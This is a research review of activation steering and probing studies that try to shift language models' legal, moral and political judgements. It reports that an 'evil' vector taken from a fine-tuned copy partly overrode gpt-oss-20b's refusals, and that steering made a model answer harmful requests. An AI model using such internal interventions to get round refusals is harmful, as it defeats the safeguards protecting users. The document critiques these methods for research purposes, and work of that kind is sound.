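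No single layer works best for every model. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered two open models and most often got the largest effect at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that results also vary with the concept, the prompt template and the dataset. Researchers therefore tend to try many combinations of layer and strength and keep the best one. This overstates the effect unless they test that combination on questions they didn't use to choose it.

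Researchers have to choose which token to record activations at and which token to add the vector at, and both choices matter. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested the recording position on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using vectors for refusing requests, mentioning a given object, adopting a style and talking nonsense. They counted a steered reply as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable.

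| Text the researchers recorded from | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question only | 48% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

Text that displays the target behaviour was a poor source of vectors on its own. The best vectors came from activations taken after the instruction, just before the model would have begun to answer. This suggests that averaging activations over finished originalist opinions would be one of the weaker ways to build an originalist vector.

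Studies differ in which tokens they add the vector to. Liga and Yu add it only to the last token of the prompt, and Ye and colleagues add it only while the model generates its answer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds it to every token. It also includes a run at α = 0, with the model always choosing its highest-scoring token, to separate any drift caused by the hardware or software from the vector's effect. A legal experiment would need that run too, because models can contradict themselves on identical legal questions even at temperature 0.

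Values of α from different experiments are not comparable. Some researchers first rescale v to length 1. *Steering Awareness* keeps the length the subtraction gave it, and Hiramatsu and colleagues set the size of the push as a multiple of the average length of the model's activations. An α of 2 may therefore be a small push in one experiment and a very large one in another.

Too strong a push makes the model produce nonsense, partly because the added vector is much larger than what the model has computed about the question. At α = 100, the invented vector (0.5, 1.0) becomes (100.5, 1.0), and the vector for a very different question, (−3, 1.0), becomes (97, 1.0). Each layer rescales its input before using it, so the later layers would receive almost the same input for both questions.

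Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, trace another kind of damage. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a query vector q with that token's key vector k, and it attends most to the tokens with the highest scores. If a researcher adds λr to the query, where r is a steering vector and λ its strength, the score of token j changes by

λ(r·kⱼ)/√d,

where d is the length of the vectors. An equal change for every token would have no effect, because only the differences between scores matter. In practice the changes are unequal and attention moves. In passages of about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention, and that stronger steering more often drew attention away from them. In the citizenship question, those tokens might well include "tourist visas". Their evidence comes from steering inside attention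 heads. A push to the residual stream alters the queries, the keys and the MLPs together, so similar damage is likely but harder to trace.

### What counts as "without prompt instructions"?

A researcher who flips a model's answer with a steering vector might report that she did it "without prompt instructions". On a loose reading, this means only that the test prompt didn't tell the model which answer or method to favour. On a strict reading, it means that no such instruction appeared at any stage, including in the texts used to compute the vector, and that the test prompt didn't name the methods or principles the model was supposed to choose among. Both readings allow a request about format, such as "answer Yes or No".

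Many steering vectors meet only the loose standard. Zeng and colleagues build theirs by instructing the model to display a trait, instructing it not to, and taking the difference between the average activations over the two sets of responses. The legal equivalent would be to compare responses to "answer as an originalist" with responses to "answer as a living constitutionalist". The resulting vector could fairly be called an indirect instruction, and it would include whatever the model associates with those words, including political conservatism if Coan and Surden's suspicion about originalism is right.

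The test prompt can also contribute to the change in the model's answer. If the prompt lists text, purpose, precedent and original meaning, and the model must choose which should govern the case, the vector only has to raise one named option above the other three. Without that list, the model might never have mentioned original meaning.

A researcher who wants to meet the strict standard has several options, none of them free of problems.

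| Source of the contrast | Invented legal example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finished texts | Originalist and living constitutionalist opinions | Opinions also differ in era, topic and politics |
| Small changes to a question | The same case with one fact altered | The facts change, not the method |
| The model's own answers | Cases it decided by text and cases it decided by purpose | The two groups may involve different areas of law |
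| A fine-tuned copy | A copy trained on originalist opinions, compared with the original | The copy learns everything else in those opinions too |

Liga and Yu use contrasting pairs that contain no instructions, such as "Lying to save lives is morally …" and "Lying to save face is morally …". Liga and Yu compare the difference within a pair to a small change of fact that flips a court's judgment. This comparison suggests a weakness in using such pairs to change a legal position, because a judge who rules differently on different facts has not changed her view of the law. A vector built from these pairs might make the model respond as if the facts were more sympathetic, without changing its reading of the law.

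Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that texts containing no instruction are a more promising source of vectors. Some of their texts contain only three worked examples of the target behaviour and a fourth that breaks off just before it. For the concept "dog", the text ends "Before bed, I like to settle down with my". A legal version could show three answers that argue from a statute's wording and then stop a fourth at "The statute covers this case because". But the vector that worked best in all three models came from texts that combined the examples with an explicit instruction.

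The loose standard is enough to show that hidden manipulation is possible, but only the strict standard supports the claim that a model has its own internal direction for a position such as originalism, which exists whether or not anyone has asked for that position by name.

### Does steering work like an unseen prompt?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that prompting and steering change the same thing. On their account, a model assigns a probability to each latent concept that might apply, such as a particular personality, and answers accordingly. They call this probability a belief. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for a concept, while steering changes the model's prior, the belief it starts with. For a concept and its opposite, their equation is

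log odds = aα + b + γNˢ.

Here b is the model's starting position, N is the number of examples in the prompt, a measures the effect of steering, and γ measures the effect of the examples. The exponent s is below 1, so each example adds less than the one before. The invented model above fits this pattern when there are no examples, since its margin is 0.8α − 0.2.

Because the terms add up, steering can substitute for examples. With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and s = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds without steering, because √16 = 4. If steering contributes 2, the model needs only 4 examples. A small amount of steering can reverse the answer when the model is near even odds, but has almost no effect when it is far from them.

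Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. They showed the model up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a persona, then asked whether it would say a given statement. The equation's predictions had a 0.98 correlation with the model's actual probabilities for steering strengths that weren't used to fit the equation.

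The fit is impressive, but within narrow limits. Each concept had only two sides, whereas a legal question may involve four or five interpretive methods. Steering typically worked at only one layer or a few, had no clear effect in some models, and stopped following the equation at extreme strengths. If the account does extend to law, a vector too weak to change a ruling by itself could still make the model give way to a weaker argument than it otherwise would, though none of the five personas tests this.

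*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) argues that steering and prompting are not equivalent inside the model. A model can read only a finite number of prompts, so prompts can produce only a finite number of activation vectors in a continuous space. A steering vector shifts the activations to another point in that space. The paper proves that, under realistic assumptions about how the model was built and trained, the probability that any prompt produces exactly that point is zero. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's activations at one token will almost surely fail to match them at the next.

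They also searched for matching prompts in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer and found none. When they filled the prompt with examples that led the model to answer harmful requests, its activations moved further from the steered model's activations, even though the steered model also answered such requests.

But an exact match is a very demanding test. The proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce identical activations, even when they differ only by a comma. Such a difference in activations doesn't show that the model has a different view of the law. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered state can come to one that a prompt produces. Bigelow and colleagues predict a model's answers rather than its exact activations. Both could be right, since steering may shift answers much as a prompt does while putting the model in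 an internal state that no prompt would produce.

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely adding a vector reproduces the effect of an instruction. They had a model respond under an instruction to be sycophantic, then fed the same response through the model without the instruction and subtracted the activations token by token to isolate what the instruction contributed. In Llama 3.2 3B, this contribution was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas h + αv adds the same amount at every token. At the layer where they added a vector, the steered activations were further from the instructed ones than the unsteered activations were, although later layers partly corrected this.

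The mismatch makes steering less effective in practice. Heyman and Vandeputte scored how strongly three models showed an undesirable trait, from 0 to 100, while keeping the text as coherent as it was under prompting. Steering with a difference of means scored between 29 and 35, while prompting scored between 72 and 96. When they trained vectors at every layer to imitate the instruction's effect, with a separate strength for each token, the scores rose to between 84 and 96, slightly higher than prompting in all three models. Steering can therefore closely imitate a prompt, but a vector trained to copy an instruction fails the strict standard.

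### Prompts and persona vectors compared

A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait such as sarcasm or empathy. Zeng and colleagues tried to build one for each of 53 traits and tested them on Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, with gpt-oss-20b scoring how strongly the replies expressed the trait. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. Traits that started lower and gained at least 10 points were steerable, and those that barely responded, or for which they could not build a vector, were intractable. Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and 1 intractable one, while gpt-oss-20b had 29, 18 and 6, respectively.

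A model that already follows precedent nearly every time can't be pushed much further in that direction. A vector that steers toward precedent would appear to fail on it, even if the same vector would work well on a model that follows precedent less often. A legal experiment should therefore steer both toward and away from precedent.

Zeng and colleagues argue that prompting alone reveals only how a model responds on the surface. Their best evidence comes from the trait "evil", for which gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples they needed. They took the vector for evil from a fine-tuned version that would write them, and added it to the original model. Replies then scored 62 for evil on average, with a standard deviation of 44, so many must have scored near one end of the scale or the other. The model still sometimes refused, often after it had begun reasoning towards a harmful answer.

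For most other traits, prompting did nearly as well. Zeng and colleagues predicted each trait's category from 20 to 40 unsteered replies, and the predictions matched the full steering experiment for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Some of that agreement is built in, because the categories depend partly on unsteered scores. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains may come from disturbing the model in general rather than from the trait itself.

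Persona vectors had the clearest advantage when the model refused to play the part. Models seldom refuse to argue as an originalist or a living constitutionalist, and Coan and Surden needed only a sentence or two to get both. Researchers can therefore test whether a model can produce originalist rulings by asking for them. Steering is more useful for testing whether a particular internal direction affects the rulings when the prompt doesn't ask for originalism.

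## What happened when researchers intervened on legal and normative judgements?

A search, mostly of preprints up to November 2026, found no experiment that pushed a model towards originalism, textualism or any other interpretive method by intervening on its internals. Researchers have used prompts to change the method. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a panel of models applied written rules to test scenarios, and most of the models read the rules broadly by default. They disagreed less when the prompt also told them how to interpret the rules.

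The closest experiments intervened inside a model to change the constitutional principles it cites, its view of whether an act is morally acceptable, or its verdict on a criminal charge or on whether someone complied with a regulation. None targeted its answers to contested legal questions. Only the experiment on criminal charges clearly changed legal outcomes, and it used questions where the law was not in dispute.

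### Which principles a model cites

The experiment closest to contested constitutional law is an informal one that a single researcher published online in 2026. With help from Claude Opus, the researcher chose 49 landmark Supreme Court cases, including *Roe v. Wade* and *Brown v. Board of Education*. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored, from 0 to 1, how much each of five principles drove each majority opinion: free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. Claude Sonnet reviewed the scores and the researcher spot-checked them, but no panel of lawyers checked them.

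Next, the researcher tested open models from several families, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The researcher gave each model the facts of each case, the legal question and the five principles, and asked how the court should rule and which principles should guide it. The tests covered both the base version of each model, which has only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version, which has been trained further to follow requests.

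At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the researcher recorded the activations at each layer and trained probes to predict Claude's scores from them. The probes used ridge regression. For one principle, this method finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ|w|².

Here yᵢ is Claude's score for case i, hᵢ is the activation vector for that case, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Each activation vector contains thousands of numbers, but there were only 49 cases. Without a penalty, a probe with so many weights can nearly always match every training score, even if the scores are random.

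A close fit to the training cases would therefore prove nothing. To get round this, the researcher trained each probe on about 39 cases and tested it on the other ten or so, rotating until every case had been in a test group. The measure was

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error from always guessing the average score).

An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The researcher also shuffled the scores among the cases and trained new probes on them. For the instruction-tuned models, probes trained on the real scores predicted better than those trained on shuffled scores more than 99% of the time in every family except Qwen 2.5 32B. Probes for the base models did not consistently do better with the real scores.

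The activations of most instruction-tuned models contained information related to Claude's scores. The researcher called this a relatively deep representation of legal concepts, because the probes worked better in later layers. In Gemma 2 27B, the components most closely tied to the scores were mainly attention heads, which attended mostly to words other than obvious keywords such as "speech" and "press". At layer 22, the heads' combined output had an average correlation of 0.882 with the scores. This is weaker evidence if, as seems likely, the correlation was measured on the same 49 cases that the researcher used to find the directions.

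Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, give a reason to doubt that a successful probe has found a legal concept. Using several thousand short passages written by a model, they trained probes to detect 26 kinds of fact that matter in trade-secret disputes, such as the plaintiff having taken no security measures. The probes separated passages with and without each fact almost perfectly in all three models they tested, but a classifier that used only the text's words and pairs of adjacent words did almost as well. The Supreme Court study has no such comparison, so its probes may have relied partly on the vocabulary of the case descriptions.

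Zhang and Ashley's three models were also base models, which makes it doubtful that base models lack legal information in general. Zhang and Ashley averaged the activations over nearly all the tokens in a passage, while the Supreme Court study used only the last token of the prompt. At that token, an instruction-tuned model is about to answer, so a probe may detect which of the five listed principles the model is about to name. A base model may not be preparing an answer. An instruction-tuned model might also identify *Roe* from its facts and use memorised information that the Court relied on privacy.

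The researcher then tried activation patching on 12 test cases, copying activations from the instruction-tuned models into their base versions at the layers where the probes had done well. The patched Gemma 2 27B cited principles much as its instruction-tuned version did. The patched Qwen 2.5 7B named the expected principles in 10 cases, compared with 7 for its instruction-tuned version. The other patched models produced mostly incoherent text, including web spam. Even the success in Gemma is hard to interpret as a change in legal outlook, because the patch may have carried over the information that someone has asked a question and wants an answer.

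### Pushing Gemma towards a principle and away from it

In the steering experiment, the researcher added a vector linked to one principle to Gemma 2 27B's activations at every token. The first vectors were at most about 2.5% of the length of the activation vector and had little effect, so the researcher tried 10%, 50% and 100%. At 10%, the text stayed readable and the cited principles changed. At 50% and above, the model wrote gibberish in several languages or repeated a single character. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), which steers models' moral choices, scales its vectors in a similar way and also describes a 10% setting.

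| Direction of the 10% push | Intended effect | Opposite effect |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the principle | Newly appeared in 11 of 25 cases | Lost rank in 4 |
| Away from the principle | Disappeared in 5 cases | Became more prominent in 7 |

Pushing the model away from a principle backfired more often than it removed the principle. In *Roe*, the unsteered model did not mention free expression. When pushed towards it, the model ranked it fifth of the five principles and added that it was not directly relevant. Free expression also appeared when the researcher pushed the model away from it. Steering worked more as intended in *Trump v. Hawaii*, the 2018 case about a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Privacy or liberty ranked fifth without steering and disappeared when the model was pushed away from it. When the model was pushed towards it, it still ranked fifth but received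 a stronger endorsement.

The 11 new appearances are the best evidence that the vectors did what the researcher intended, but they may be weak evidence. The prompt had already listed all five principles, so the model only had to include one more. And a principle missing from the unsteered answer can only change place by appearing. Almost any disturbance would probably have added missing principles in some cases.

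The researcher doesn't report a push of the same size in a random direction, which would have shown how many of the changes to the list of principles were specific to the direction used. Shuffling the scores tested whether the probes had found a real pattern, but not whether pushing along that pattern has a different effect from pushing in other directions. The researcher could have combined the two controls by steering along directions from the probes trained on shuffled scores. It would also help to know how much the list of principles changes between two unsteered runs, since models can give different answers to the same legal question.

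The study measured which principles the model cited and in what order, but not how often the model changed its answer about who should win. The *Roe* answer looks like a surface shift, since the model mentioned free expression only to say that it hardly mattered. Citing a principle is also different from having an interpretive method, because two judges can both rely on due process and disagree about whether its meaning is fixed.

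The researcher concluded that steering could change the output, but often in unpredictable ways. The researcher also warned that a steered opinion can look much like a normal one, which is a good reason to test a steered model on more than a few cases.

### Moral judgements and very small shifts

Liga and Yu measured the model's answers directly, but on moral rather than legal questions. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on 284 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Stealing to save lives is …" and "Stealing for personal gain is …". The model could complete each sentence with a permissive word such as "acceptable" or a restrictive one such as "wrong". The logit margin was the score for the permissive words minus the score for the restrictive ones.

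Liga and Yu expanded a smaller set into the 284 pairs by making small changes, such as replacing "morally" with "ethically" or adding "In general" at the start, so the pairs are not independent tests. If steering works on one sentence, it will probably work on most of its variants.

In the main experiment, the researchers added a contrast vector to the outputs of ten MLP layers at the last token of the prompt. To separate real effects from noise, they first applied the same kind of intervention to neutral prompts such as "The capital of France is" and measured how far the margin moved. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those movements, 0.078 logits, and counted a moral pair as a success only if its margin moved further than that in the expected direction.

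| Steering strength α | Successes out of 284 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 2 | 0.7% |
| −1.0 | 3 | 1.1% |
| −0.8 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2.1% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 3.5% |
| 1.2 | 57 | 20.1% |

The headline result is the 20.1% success rate at a strength of 1.2, but when Liga and Yu set the threshold, they tested neutral prompts, on topics such as geography and the weather, only at strengths up to 1.0. By definition, about 5% of those neutral measurements were above the threshold, or roughly 2.5% in each direction if the movements were symmetrical. Moral prompts passed it about as often, at 2.1% for a strength of 0.8 and 3.5% for 1.0. The success rate rises sharply only at 1.2, where there is no neutral measurement for comparison. The rise may be a real effect on moral judgement, but the margins on neutral prompts might also have jumped at that strength.

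Liga and Yu chose a strength of 1.2, the highest they tried, because it gave the best result on the same 284 pairs. They acknowledge that choosing it this way can inflate the apparent success.

The threshold is very low. If only the permissive and restrictive answers are possible, a margin of m gives the permissive answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The table shows what happens when a shift only just reaches the threshold, and includes the lower threshold of 0.039 that Liga and Yu used for editing individual neurons.

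| Chance of a permissive answer before | After a shift of 0.078 | After a shift of 0.039 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| 90% | 90.7% | 90.3% |

Raising the probability of a permissive answer from 40% to 50% takes a shift of about 0.41 logits, more than five times the main threshold for success. An intervention can therefore count as a success even if nobody reading the model's answers would notice the change.

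At the best steering strength, the margin moved in the permissive direction for 278 of the 284 pairs and in the restrictive direction for the other 6. Liga and Yu also report that steering raised the number of permissive answers from 253 to 278. These are different quantities, and it would be an unlikely coincidence if both were 278. If 253 pairs did start with a permissive answer, at most 31 could have switched to one.

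### What "100% of pairs flipped" means

In the second experiment, Liga and Yu changed only the few neurons in two late layers, 28 and 31, that differed most between the two prompts of a pair. They report that changing one neuron flipped 89.1% of pairs, and that changing five or ten flipped all of them. Changing the neurons in the opposite direction reversed the effect in 88.7% of pairs with one neuron and in all pairs with five or ten.

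A "flip" here appears to mean that the margin moved by more than 0.039 logits in the desired direction. The answer can't have changed in all 284 pairs if 253 were already permissive. Someone who reads only the results summary could easily take "100% flips" to mean that five neurons control whether the model approves of an act.

Liga and Yu chose the direction of each push in a way that made a flip even easier. To set each neuron's sign, they ran a trial push on the same prompt they later scored, and kept whichever sign raised the permissive margin.

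Suppose, as an invented example, that pushing five randomly chosen neurons changes the margin by +0.02, −0.01, +0.015, −0.02 and −0.005 logits, which add up to zero. If we test each neuron first and reverse the push on the three with negative effects, the total becomes 0.07. That easily passes the neuron threshold, even though the neurons have no particular connection to morality. As long as small effects roughly add up, this procedure will move the margin in the intended direction with almost any set of neurons. It is also unsurprising that reversing the pushes reverses the change, because an effect roughly proportional to the push changes sign when the push does.

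To show that the selected neurons have a distinctive effect, Liga and Yu would need to compare them with random neurons whose signs were chosen in the same way. They list random and shuffled directions among their next steps, so they have not yet shown this.

The paper suggests that the neuron edits worked better than the ten-layer push because they concentrate the effect and keep layers from cancelling each other out. A simpler explanation is that the neuron edits were larger. In the ten-layer experiment, the push at each layer had a length of 1.2/√10 (about 0.38) times the typical spread of the activations there. In the neuron experiment, each of the five neurons moved by 1.2 times that spread, for a combined length of 1.2 × √5 (about 2.7) times the spread. Going by the paper's formulas, the five-neuron push was about seven times as long in each layer it touched.

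### Were the neutral prompts really being steered?

Liga and Yu report that steering left the model's output on neutral prompts unchanged in all 852 comparisons. This would be good evidence that the intervention affects moral judgements and little else, if the steering was active during these comparisons.

Liga and Yu's description doesn't make clear whether the vectors were active on the neutral prompts in these comparisons. They added the vectors through hooks, pieces of code that alter a layer's activations while the model runs. They used no mask for the moral prompts, but for the neutral prompts they used one and write that the hooks were "inert unless that position is active". They don't say whether the last position counted as active. If it didn't, the steered and unsteered outputs had to match. The vectors must have been active on neutral prompts at some stage, since the threshold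 of 0.078 comes from movements they caused, but that was a separate measurement.

Even with the hooks active, identical outputs on neutral prompts would be weak evidence that the intervention affects only moral judgements. The model always chose its highest-scoring token, and a shift of a few hundredths of a logit won't stop it from completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Most of the moral answers probably stayed the same too. A fairer test would compare the average margin shift on moral and neutral prompts at the same strength.

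Larger shifts in moral preferences seem possible. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), adding and subtracting vectors for consequentialist, emotional and relational considerations moved models' preferred actions in opposite directions. Applying the consequentialist and emotional vectors more strongly lowered accuracy on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement, though the relational vector did little harm. Applying vectors very strongly also worsened performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts.

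### Turning guilty verdicts into acquittals

The strongest evidence that an internal intervention can change a legal outcome comes from a study of Chinese criminal law. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model finds a defendant guilty even though the facts do not support the charge. They gave the base versions of Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B a description of the facts and a charge, and asked whether the facts established the charge.

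Wang and colleagues built their test from real cases with guilty verdicts. They had a model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rewrite each case to change one legally decisive fact. For example, the defendant might now be stopping an ongoing attack, or be too young to be criminally responsible. Two criminal-law students checked every pair of original and rewritten cases, and a law professor settled their disagreements. The final set has 11,478 pairs covering 261 charges.

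Wang and colleagues first steered the models temporarily. Using training pairs for which the model had answered both versions correctly, they subtracted the mean activation for the guilty versions from the mean for the not-guilty versions. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations on new cases that it had wrongly judged guilty (624 cases for Qwen3-8B). Adding the vector in the middle layers lowered the guilty margin. Subtracting it generally had the opposite effect, and random vectors of the same length had smaller and less consistent effects. Neither the Supreme Court study nor Liga and Yu's experiment used both separate test cases and random vectors.

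Next, the researchers looked for a push strong enough to change the verdict in each case. They found one for 71% to 83% of the cases with Qwen3-8B, depending on the type of defence and how they computed the direction, and for only 23% to 52% with GLM-4-9B. But they built each direction partly from the case's own guilty version, so the push could have included information about which fact had changed. Someone steering a model on a new case would not normally have a matched version.

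The same pushes weakened correct guilty verdicts. When Wang and colleagues applied each push to the guilty version of the same case in Qwen3-8B, the guilty margin fell by 0.35 to 0.67 logits on average. They tried to prevent this by removing the part of each push that overlapped with directions affecting correct guilty verdicts. This reduced the damage in the cases they could still correct, but the share of cases they could correct fell to between 10% and 20%. The pushes apparently worked mostly by making the model less likely to answer "guilty" in general, rather than by improving how it handled the particular defence.

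Wang and colleagues computed separate vectors for three types of defence: the act did not meet the definition of the crime, the act was justified, or the defendant could not be held responsible. Each vector lowered the guilty margin on all three types, in both models. A vector from self-defence cases could therefore push a model towards acquittal in a case where the defence is the defendant's age, even though the legal reasons are quite different.

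### Making the change permanent without acquitting everyone

Wang and colleagues' main method, PROSE, changes the model's weights so that the correction lasts. For each training case, it looks for a small push that turns the wrong verdict. It then calculates a change to the weights of one layer that reproduces these pushes but has as little effect as possible on cases the model already gets right. If ΔW is the change to the weights, it minimises

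‖ΔW·K − T‖²/n + μ‖ΔW‖² + Σₐ ωₐ‖ΔW·Kₐ‖²/nₐ.

K contains the layer's inputs for the cases to correct, T contains the pushes that would correct them, and n is the number of columns in K. The second term keeps the change small. The third penalises any effect on three groups of cases that should not change, with inputs Kₐ and penalty weights ωₐ.

The table shows what happened on test pairs where the model had originally answered "guilty" for both versions.

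| Result on test pairs | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guilty verdicts corrected | 85% | 67% |
| Matching correct guilty verdicts kept | 91% | 94% |
| Both in the same pair | 76% | 62% |
| Corrected, without the third term | 71% | 99.8% |
| Kept, without the third term | 41% | 3% |

Without the third term, the edited GLM-4-9B acquitted almost every defendant, so a researcher who measured only the wrong verdicts would have judged that version almost completely successful.

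Wang and colleagues also compared PROSE with subtracting a constant from every guilty margin, choosing the constant so that both methods corrected the same share of wrong verdicts. Subtracting the constant overturned 17.5% of the correct guilty verdicts in Qwen3-8B and 24.3% in GLM-4-9B, while PROSE overturned 8.5% and 7.1%. So PROSE did more than make the models generally more lenient, although it had this effect too.

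The improvement was smaller on cases from other collections, where Wang and colleagues removed evidence instead of adding a defence. In one set of 200 cases, the share of wrong guilty verdicts on insufficient evidence fell from 63% to 50% in Qwen3-8B and from 84% to 49% in GLM-4-9B. Wrong acquittals rose from 3% to 14% in Qwen and from about 0% to 8% in GLM. Ordinary fine-tuning did far better than PROSE on the matched pairs, but on these cases it produced guilty verdicts about 97% of the time when the evidence was insufficient. Fine-tuning had probably taught the model to spot some feature of the rewritten cases. A legal steering experiment could have the same problem if all its test questions came from the same template as its training texts.

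Wang and colleagues used uncontested legal questions. They kept a pair only if two reviewers agreed, or the professor decided, that the new fact defeated the charge. A textualist and a purposivist would presumably both acquit a child below the age of criminal responsibility, for example. The intervention corrected mistakes about how facts affect a verdict, which is evidence that intervening inside a model can change its verdicts. It doesn't show whether the same could be done to a model's reading of a disputed clause.

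### Compliance verdicts that hardly moved

Steering a verdict does not always work. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, asked models whether the conduct described in a case complied with a given rule, across 20 areas such as data protection and finance. Before intervening on the models, they deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or changed "must" to "must not". These edits changed the four general-purpose models' verdicts only 7% to 9% of the time on average, although the models were right in 90% to 92% of cases with the original rules.

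The models could evidently decide most cases from the facts alone. In the minority of cases where deleting the rule made a correct verdict wrong, swapping the rule also changed the verdict at least 73% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues add that their standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, so it may sometimes have omitted the relevant part. An experiment on interpretive method would need cases in which the rule affects the answer, because otherwise a model could adopt a new way of reading rules and still give the same verdicts.

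Sadhu and colleagues then steered Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with the difference between average activations for compliant and non-compliant cases. They hoped to improve accuracy on cases where the verdict had stayed the same however the rule was changed. On those cases, the 8B model was 92.8% accurate without steering and between 92.3% and 92.5% with it. The 70B model started at 92.1% and stayed between 91.7% and 92.3%. Accuracy changed most on cases where altering the rule had often altered the verdict, falling from 79.2% to 73.3% when they steered the 70B model towards "non-compliant". No setting produced a statistically significant improvement, and Sadhu and colleagues treat the significant declines as exploratory because they did not correct for making 16 comparisons.

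The result is weak evidence against steering in general. The steering may have been too weak, since its strength never went above 1 along a normalised direction, whereas Wang and colleagues used a strength of 3 in their first test. Accuracy can also hide changes, because it stays the same if steering makes some wrong verdicts right and an equal number of right verdicts wrong. The vector represented an outcome, "compliant", not a way of reading rules, so if steering had worked, it might have made the models more lenient about every rule without changing how they interpreted any of them.

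## Is a shifted answer a change of legal view or of political side?

A model steered towards originalism may start to rule against abortion rights, affirmative action and gun control. Those rulings fit originalism as many of its defenders apply it. They also fit the usual positions of the Republican Party, so a model that had simply become more conservative would give the same answers.

In the United States, interpretive method and party go together often enough that mistaking a change in one for a change in the other is a serious problem. Republican presidents appointed Scalia, Thomas and Gorsuch, three of the best-known originalist justices. The match is loose, since a Republican president also appointed Justice Brennan, who defended living constitutionalism. But a model's training data probably includes a lot of text that describes originalism as the conservative approach. Coan and Surden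 suspected that their one-sentence instruction to be originalist had also made the models more conservative.

A steering vector can pick up the same association without any instruction. Suppose that 90% of the originalist opinions in one set of texts reach a conservative result, compared with 20% of the living constitutionalist opinions in the other set. If method and result each add their own direction to the activations, m for originalism and c for a conservative result, the difference of means is

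v = m + (0.9 − 0.2)c = m + 0.7c.

Adding v then pushes the model towards conservative results as well as towards originalism. It is unknown how large the political part of a real originalist vector would be. But researchers have steered several models along political lines, and their results give some idea of how that part might affect a legal answer.

### A left–right direction in three older models

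Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna with about 7 billion parameters each. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 politicians, made up of the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress. Just before the model wrote each statement, they recorded the outputs of its 1,024 attention heads. They then trained a probe on each head's output to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on votes in Congress and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

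In each model, the best single head's predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the real ranking of politicians left out of the training. The correlation was only about 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores.

The prompts contained little apart from a name, so the probes might only have picked up information the models had memorized about each politician. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without retraining them, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels score the slant of news articles. An outlet's name can also trigger memorized information, but the models evidently represent politicians and outlets along much the same axis.

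Kim and colleagues then used the probes' weights as steering vectors. They changed between 16 and 96 heads at a time and had the models write 1,134 short statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and same-sex marriage. GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement, and on a sample of 21 its ratings agreed closely with the average rating of ten people of mixed politics. The correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. It was strongest on immigration and abortion, and weakest on free speech and trust in science.

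One example concerns a question that has divided the Supreme Court. Without steering, Llama 2 defended same-sex marriage as a fundamental right. When steered toward the political right, it first wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, then that marriage should be between a man and a woman because that is the traditional and biblical definition. The model more or less changed its answer, but it argued from the Bible and never mentioned the Fourteenth Amendment. Political steering can therefore change a model's answer to a constitutional question without giving it a way to interpret the Constitution.

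### Three kinds of change in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a party direction in the small model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. She ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the model and trained a probe at each layer to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. At layer 18 of 32, the probe's direction had an AUC of 0.945. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.935 under cross-validation, which tests a probe on tweets it was not trained on.

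The difference of means at the same layer had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap between this and the probe's AUC as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. She may be right, but the gap alone doesn't show it, because the probe's direction is also a single dimension. The gap could instead arise because a probe can learn to discount variation in the tweets' topic, length and tone, which a difference of means can't do.

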